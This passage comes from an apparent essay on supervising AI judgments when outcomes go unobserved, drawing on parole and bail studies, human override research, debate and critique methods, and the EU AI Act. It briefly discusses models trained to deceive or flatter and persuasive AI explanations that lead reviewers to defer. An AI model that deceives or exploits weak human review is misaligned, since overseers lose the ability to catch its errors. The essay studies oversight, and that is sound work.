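6. AI systems must therefore do these tasks reliably the first time, and human approval can't train them to. The alternatives are to train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or to improve supervision by breaking hard judgments into easier ones. Neither has yet been shown to work for these tasks.

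Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that doubles the odds that a system is safe, and the odds start out even. If the papers are independent, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on a single assumption, so that the other nine add nothing to the first, it falls only to 33%. Someone who combined these dependent papers as if they were independent would understate the chance of danger by a factor of more than 300, even if every paper was accurate about its own uncertainty.

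The best evidence on the other side comes from tasks that researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in smaller models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and also worked on a separate benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because they could use a benchmark to test whether a fix worked, instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. They acknowledge in the full paper that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. So the experiment shows how much AI can do where Bowkis and colleagues' second premise doesn't apply, but it doesn't refute the premise.

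Others question how much safety research that premise covers. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, published a year earlier, argues that much of this research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Leike likewise thinks that evaluating safety research is easier than doing it, and that the first automated researcher only needs to be slightly smarter than people. Both could be right about most experiments, but a safety assessment still needs someone to decide what the experiments imply about a system more capable than any tested.

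Charlie Griffin, also of the institute, made a related point in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. A company can test an AI's ideas for making models more capable by trying them, while some safety ideas are unsafe to test directly. One commenter replied that AI progress has been continuous, with small gaps between models. Small gaps help if each new model resembles the last closely enough for old tests to remain informative, but they don't reveal an error that every test misses. The same commenter noted that people also struggle to do safety research without a measurable goal. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, so the disagreement is about whether AI would make the problem worse.

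The fourth premise is the least certain part of the argument. Unfamiliar mistakes are hard to spot by reading an AI's work, but they should be easier to detect by comparing it with the work of people who studied the same question independently, since those people would be less likely to make them. Neither check would catch mistakes that AI systems learned from people.

### When the mistake hides the answer

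All these methods assume that errors on cases a supervisor can check resemble errors on cases the supervisor can't. This assumption fails most badly when a case is uncheckable for the same reason that experts misjudge it. The parole board refused prisoners 5 and 6 because it overestimated how dangerous they were, and because they weren't released, no one could observe the outcome that would have exposed the mistake.

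Suppose a board hears 1,000 applicants, including 100 elderly men like these. It refuses all 100 and releases 300 of the others. An AI trained on the board's decisions predicts that all the elderly men would be arrested if released, but only five would be. A dissenting commissioner predicts that none would be.

| | Right about the 300 released | Right about all 900 ordinary applicants | Right about the 100 elderly men | Right overall |
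|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 80% | 80% | 5% | 72.5% |
| Dissenting commissioner | 78% | 78% | 95% | 79.7% |

The supervisor sees only the first column of results, where the AI is ahead. Cases from another 3,000 released prisoners would make the supervisor more confident in the wrong ranking. Any system that gave judges more weight for scoring well on these cases would take weight from the judge who was right about the elderly men.

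Delay can cause a similar problem. A test that uses only outcomes that arrive quickly could give therapists a good score for judging a patient's mood within a session, even if they had no skill at predicting relapse. An expert panel that grades only the cases it finds clear would also leave out the cases where its members are most likely to be wrong.

### Hiding outcomes on purpose

A researcher can test this assumption in a field where the outcomes are known. The researcher hides some of the outcomes, scores the AI on the rest, predicts how accurate it will be on the hidden cases, and then checks the prediction. The hidden outcomes have to be the kind that would be missing in practice, because hiding a random selection would make the hidden cases similar to the visible ones and the test too easy.

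The old Pennsylvania parole records would suit such a test, because the board released about 85% of the people whose cases it decided. A researcher could imitate New York's stricter board by hiding the outcomes of everyone except the people interviewers rated safest. If an AI trained and tested on the visible cases did almost as well on the hidden ones, that would be evidence that its score carries over. Laqueur and Copus ran a test of this kind on men whom the New York board had refused, and their model did well on arrests overall but less well on violent felonies.

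The choice of field also matters. Weather forecasters have excellent records of outcomes, but they learned from them, so their judgments are a poor model of a psychiatrist's. A better choice is a field where somebody recorded the outcomes but the experts rarely saw them. As with tests of an AI's confidence, the field should include some cases that nearly all the experts got wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI on completed AI safety research projects whose results appeared after its training data ended. The AI would judge each project from its early notes, and the finished work would show whether that judgment was right. This test would use results instead of the researchers' preferences used in *TASTE*, but it would cover only projects that somebody thought worth finishing.

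One successful test would not be enough, because even thousands of cases from one parole board come from a single field with its own habits. Suppose researchers ran such tests in ten fields and found that accuracy was 2 to 15 points lower on the hidden cases than on the visible ones. A supervisor in an eleventh field could then reasonably subtract 15 points from an AI's score before deciding whether to rely on it. If the drop was 2 points in some fields and 40 in others, the supervisor would first need to know which fields the eleventh most resembled.

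## Human review of individual AI judgments

Even if an AI has scored well on test cases, many institutions want a person to check each of its judgments and overrule the ones that look wrong. This improves accuracy only if the reviewer can tell which judgments are wrong, and a reviewer who rarely learns the outcomes has had little chance to develop that skill. In one large study of bail decisions, most reviewers made an algorithm's decisions worse, though a few improved them.

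### When overruling helps

Review changes nothing when the reviewer accepts the AI's judgment, so only the overruled cases matter. On those cases, the reviewer has to be right more often than the AI. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, exactly one of them is right each time, so overrides help only if more than half of them are correct. If the AI is right in a share a of all cases, the reviewer overrules a share o, and a share h of the overrides are correct, accuracy after review is

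a + o(2h − 1)

Suppose an AI judges 80 of 100 parole applicants correctly, and a commissioner working alone would judge 65 correctly. If they disagree on 35 applicants, the AI is right on 25 of those and the commissioner on 10.

| What the commissioner overrules | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 10 cases, each for a specific reason | 7 | 3 | 84% |
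| 20 cases, some on a hunch | 8 | 12 | 76% |
| All 35 disagreements | 10 | 25 | 65% |

The commissioner is less accurate than the AI overall, but can still improve on the AI's decisions by overruling it only for a specific reason, such as a threat the applicant made at the hearing. Overruling it on hunches makes the decisions worse. If the commissioner overrules the AI whenever they disagree, the final decisions are the same ones the commissioner would have made without it.

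Without outcomes, nobody can fill in the two middle columns, and knowing only some outcomes can mislead. A later arrest can show that a release was a mistake, but nothing shows that a refusal was, so a commissioner who learns from visible mistakes will learn mainly to be stricter.

Review also can't fix errors that the AI and the reviewer share, such as overestimating the danger from elderly men like prisoners 5 and 6. An AI trained on outcome data, in this case arrest records, might avoid that error and recommend releasing the two men, but the commissioner would probably overrule it.

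### Hiring managers and a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Employees hired after that stayed about 25% longer, an important gain in jobs that half of new employees left within about three months.

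The researchers then studied 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the test's introduction. A hire counted as an exception if the manager chose a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people whose time in the job was about 6% shorter.

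The exceptions were not randomly assigned. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned down offers would appear to have overruled the test. To address this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Compared with red applicants hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer and passed-over yellows 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed about 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was too imprecise to support a conclusion. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that workers hired as exceptions made up for their shorter stays by working faster.

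These managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to notice their own mistakes. But the jobs were simple, and Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's impressions may be worth more for skilled work.

### Judges and bail recommendations

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases in which 62 judges in a large US city decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

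A judge might overrule an algorithm just because its designers were stricter about whom to release. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 80% it rated safest. Because the court assigned cases almost at random, they could use differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

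On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the rest but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. The better judges paid attention to useful warnings, such as a court officer's note that a defendant might harm someone. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while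 on release.

A supervisor might want to let only the best 10% of judges overrule the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them. Without the near-random assignment of cases, the records would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges being worse than the algorithm, depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved.

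### A randomized trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomised whether the judge in each of 1,891 cases saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool. The judge either required cash bail or released the person without payment. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 70% to 76%, but didn't significantly change the judge's error rate.

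This design avoids part of the selective labels problem. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without advice, a judge releases 700, of whom 560 behave and 140 don't. With advice, the judge releases 720, of whom 585 behave and 135 don't. Nobody can count the people detained unnecessarily, but their number equals all those who would behave if released, minus those who were released and behaved. Random assignment makes the number who would behave if released about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the groups are compared. The advice prevented 25 unnecessary detentions and 5 mistaken releases, even though the total number of errors in each group is unknown.

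A parole board could test its reviewers with the same calculation if it let the AI's decisions stand in a random half of cases, but few boards would agree to that. Other trials in the PSA series, including one in Utah that *Triage Score* (2026) describes, should provide more evidence on advice.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the PSA alone would have made more errors than the judge, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved without it. This seems to contradict the study of 62 judges, partly because the PSA was stricter than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge without advice required it in 25%. Police arrested about 5% of the defendants for a new violent crime, so a stricter system will almost inevitably make more errors on that measure. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate fixed.

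### Relying on AI too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's judgment when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Over-reliance seems to be less of a problem in courts than many people feared. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk tools in criminal justice and found that the tools had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often overruled the tools, and in Virginia a sentencing tool's influence shrank over time.

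Overconfidence is one cause of under-reliance. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005), participants guessed whether other people supported assisted suicide for the terminally ill, using five facts such as age and religious attendance. They could click to see a formula's prediction, and they knew the formula had been right 77% of the time on similar people. In the first experiment, they looked at it on fewer than half of the trials. Afterwards, they estimated that they had been right about half the time or more when they went against the formula, but they had been right only about a quarter of the time. At that rate, they would get about 50 fewer answers right per 100 overrides than if they had followed the formula.

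Telling participants the right answer after each of 120 cases did not reduce their overconfidence or improve their accuracy. In the third experiment, some participants instead saw how far their average confidence had exceeded their accuracy on 60 earlier cases, and then had to answer questions about the gap from memory. They then consulted the formula on 68% of trials and got 68% of answers right, compared with 48% and 64% for a control group. A supervisor could give professional reviewers a similar summary, but only from cases with known answers. The participants in these two experiments were students, so professionals might respond differently.

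Reviewers may have good reason to ignore some differences in scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but showing officers the more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The result would be the same if officers had ignored the scores completely, and admissions has no agreed right answer that could show whether they should have.

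Reviewers may be more likely to over-rely on a recommendation when it protects them from blame. Albright, an economist, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%, perhaps because judges faced less blame for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation.

The evidence is mixed on the most important question, whether reviewers intervene in the right cases. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to correct its least accurate recommendations. They also cite a study of child abuse hotline workers who were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

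### Breaking a judgment into parts

A reviewer who can't tell whether a conclusion is right may still be able to check the facts behind it. Suppose an AI rates a prisoner as high-risk because he has three violent convictions and threatened an officer last year, and because men with such records often reoffend. The reviewer can check the first two claims in the prisoner's file and the third against published research. If the file shows only one conviction, the reviewer can correct the error and run the AI again without predicting whether the man will reoffend.

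Checking the facts behind an AI's judgment doesn't establish how much each fact should count. Dawes found that people are poor at combining evidence, so a reviewer who accepts every fact may still be wrong to reject the conclusion.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI fact-checker could help people check 1,918 sentences from another AI's answers. The fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed people different parts of this output. When the fact-checker was least sure, people did best if they saw only the search results and quotations. Seeing the AI's verdict and confidence led them to trust it too much. As people gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and help that steered them more strongly toward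 an answer made their judgments worse.

The study scored everyone against labels from careful human raters. A search can usually find evidence about a factual claim, but not about a prisoner's future behaviour.

### Critiques and debate

An AI can also criticize another AI's work, so that the reviewer only has to judge whether the criticism is fair. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a reviewer who receives a persuasive explanation may defer to it, which would remove the benefit of having a human reviewer. The risk is greater if training on approval has already taught the model to be persuasive. Jain and colleagues note that on code with known bugs, OpenAI's bug-finding model did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

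In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Researchers hope that a false argument is easier to spot when an opponent is trying to expose it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested this on questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debates and 60% of the time without help. These questions also had known answers. Jain and colleagues say experiments suggest that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

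In a parole case, neither debater knows whether the prisoner will reoffend. One of them could still correct a commissioner's mistaken belief by citing research on age and crime. But if no such research exists, the debater who repeats what the commissioner already believes has the advantage.

### Dividing cases by confidence

People can judge only the cases where the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while a majority vote of people was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also giving people the evidence raised it to 91.3%.

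This worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated. The researchers could check the calibration because they had an answer key, which they also used to choose the confidence level below which people took over.

Without outcome feedback, the same method could send reviewers the wrong cases. The invented AI trained on psychiatrists' predictions was badly overconfident about patients with a notorious old offence, but rightly unsure about those who had made recent threats. Dividing cases by confidence would send the patients who had made threats to a psychiatrist and leave those with an old offence unchecked. A psychiatrist who did review the unchecked cases would probably agree with the AI. A supervisor should also send reviewers a random sample of confident judgments, and look for evidence that came from neither the AI nor the profession.

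### The legal duty in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants and, in law enforcement, assessing whether someone will reoffend. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. Under Article 26, organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

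The Act originally applied these duties to hiring and law enforcement from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so organizations should check which date applies to their system.

The duty of human review can ensure that someone has the power to stop an obvious mistake, but not that overrides are correct. The judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had training on the scoring system and could overrule it for any reason, yet most made its decisions worse. Reviewers' competence is also hard to establish in fields where nobody knows how accurate the experts are.

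Organizations could make the duty more useful by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that this reduces over-reliance, and the records would also show how often the AI changes a reviewer's mind. Reviewers could also write down a specific reason for each override. A supervisor without outcome data could then at least check how many overrides rested on a verifiable error in the file and how many on a general impression.

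### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Some arguments for human review would hold even if it didn't make decisions more accurate. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) observes that people may consider human decisions morally better and more legitimate. They may also want someone who can step in when the data contain errors or the case is unusual.

Appeals are a good way to find such errors, because the person affected often knows things that the AI and the reviewer don't. If a prisoner's file lists his brother's convictions by mistake, the prisoner can point this out, and the reviewer can confirm the error without any record of past outcomes.

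Human review also makes someone accountable. An official can explain a decision to the person it affects, answer for it in court and lose their job over it. But this accountability has little value if the official just approves whatever the AI recommends, and Albright's results suggest that a recommendation can even shield officials from blame.

Other decisions, such as how long someone should serve for murder, depend on values. In an online discussion of their research, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that people are by definition the source of information about human values. A commenter replied that if an AI could accurately predict what a committee would decide, the committee wouldn't need to meet. The researchers answered that people would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate. Prisoners and victims may care who made the decision as well as what it was.

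A parole board can act on its values without overruling individual risk predictions. It can set a minimum time to serve for each crime and a limit on the risk it will accept, then apply both rules to everyone. By Angelova and colleagues' measure, a judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers but releases people in the order the algorithm ranks them loses no accuracy.
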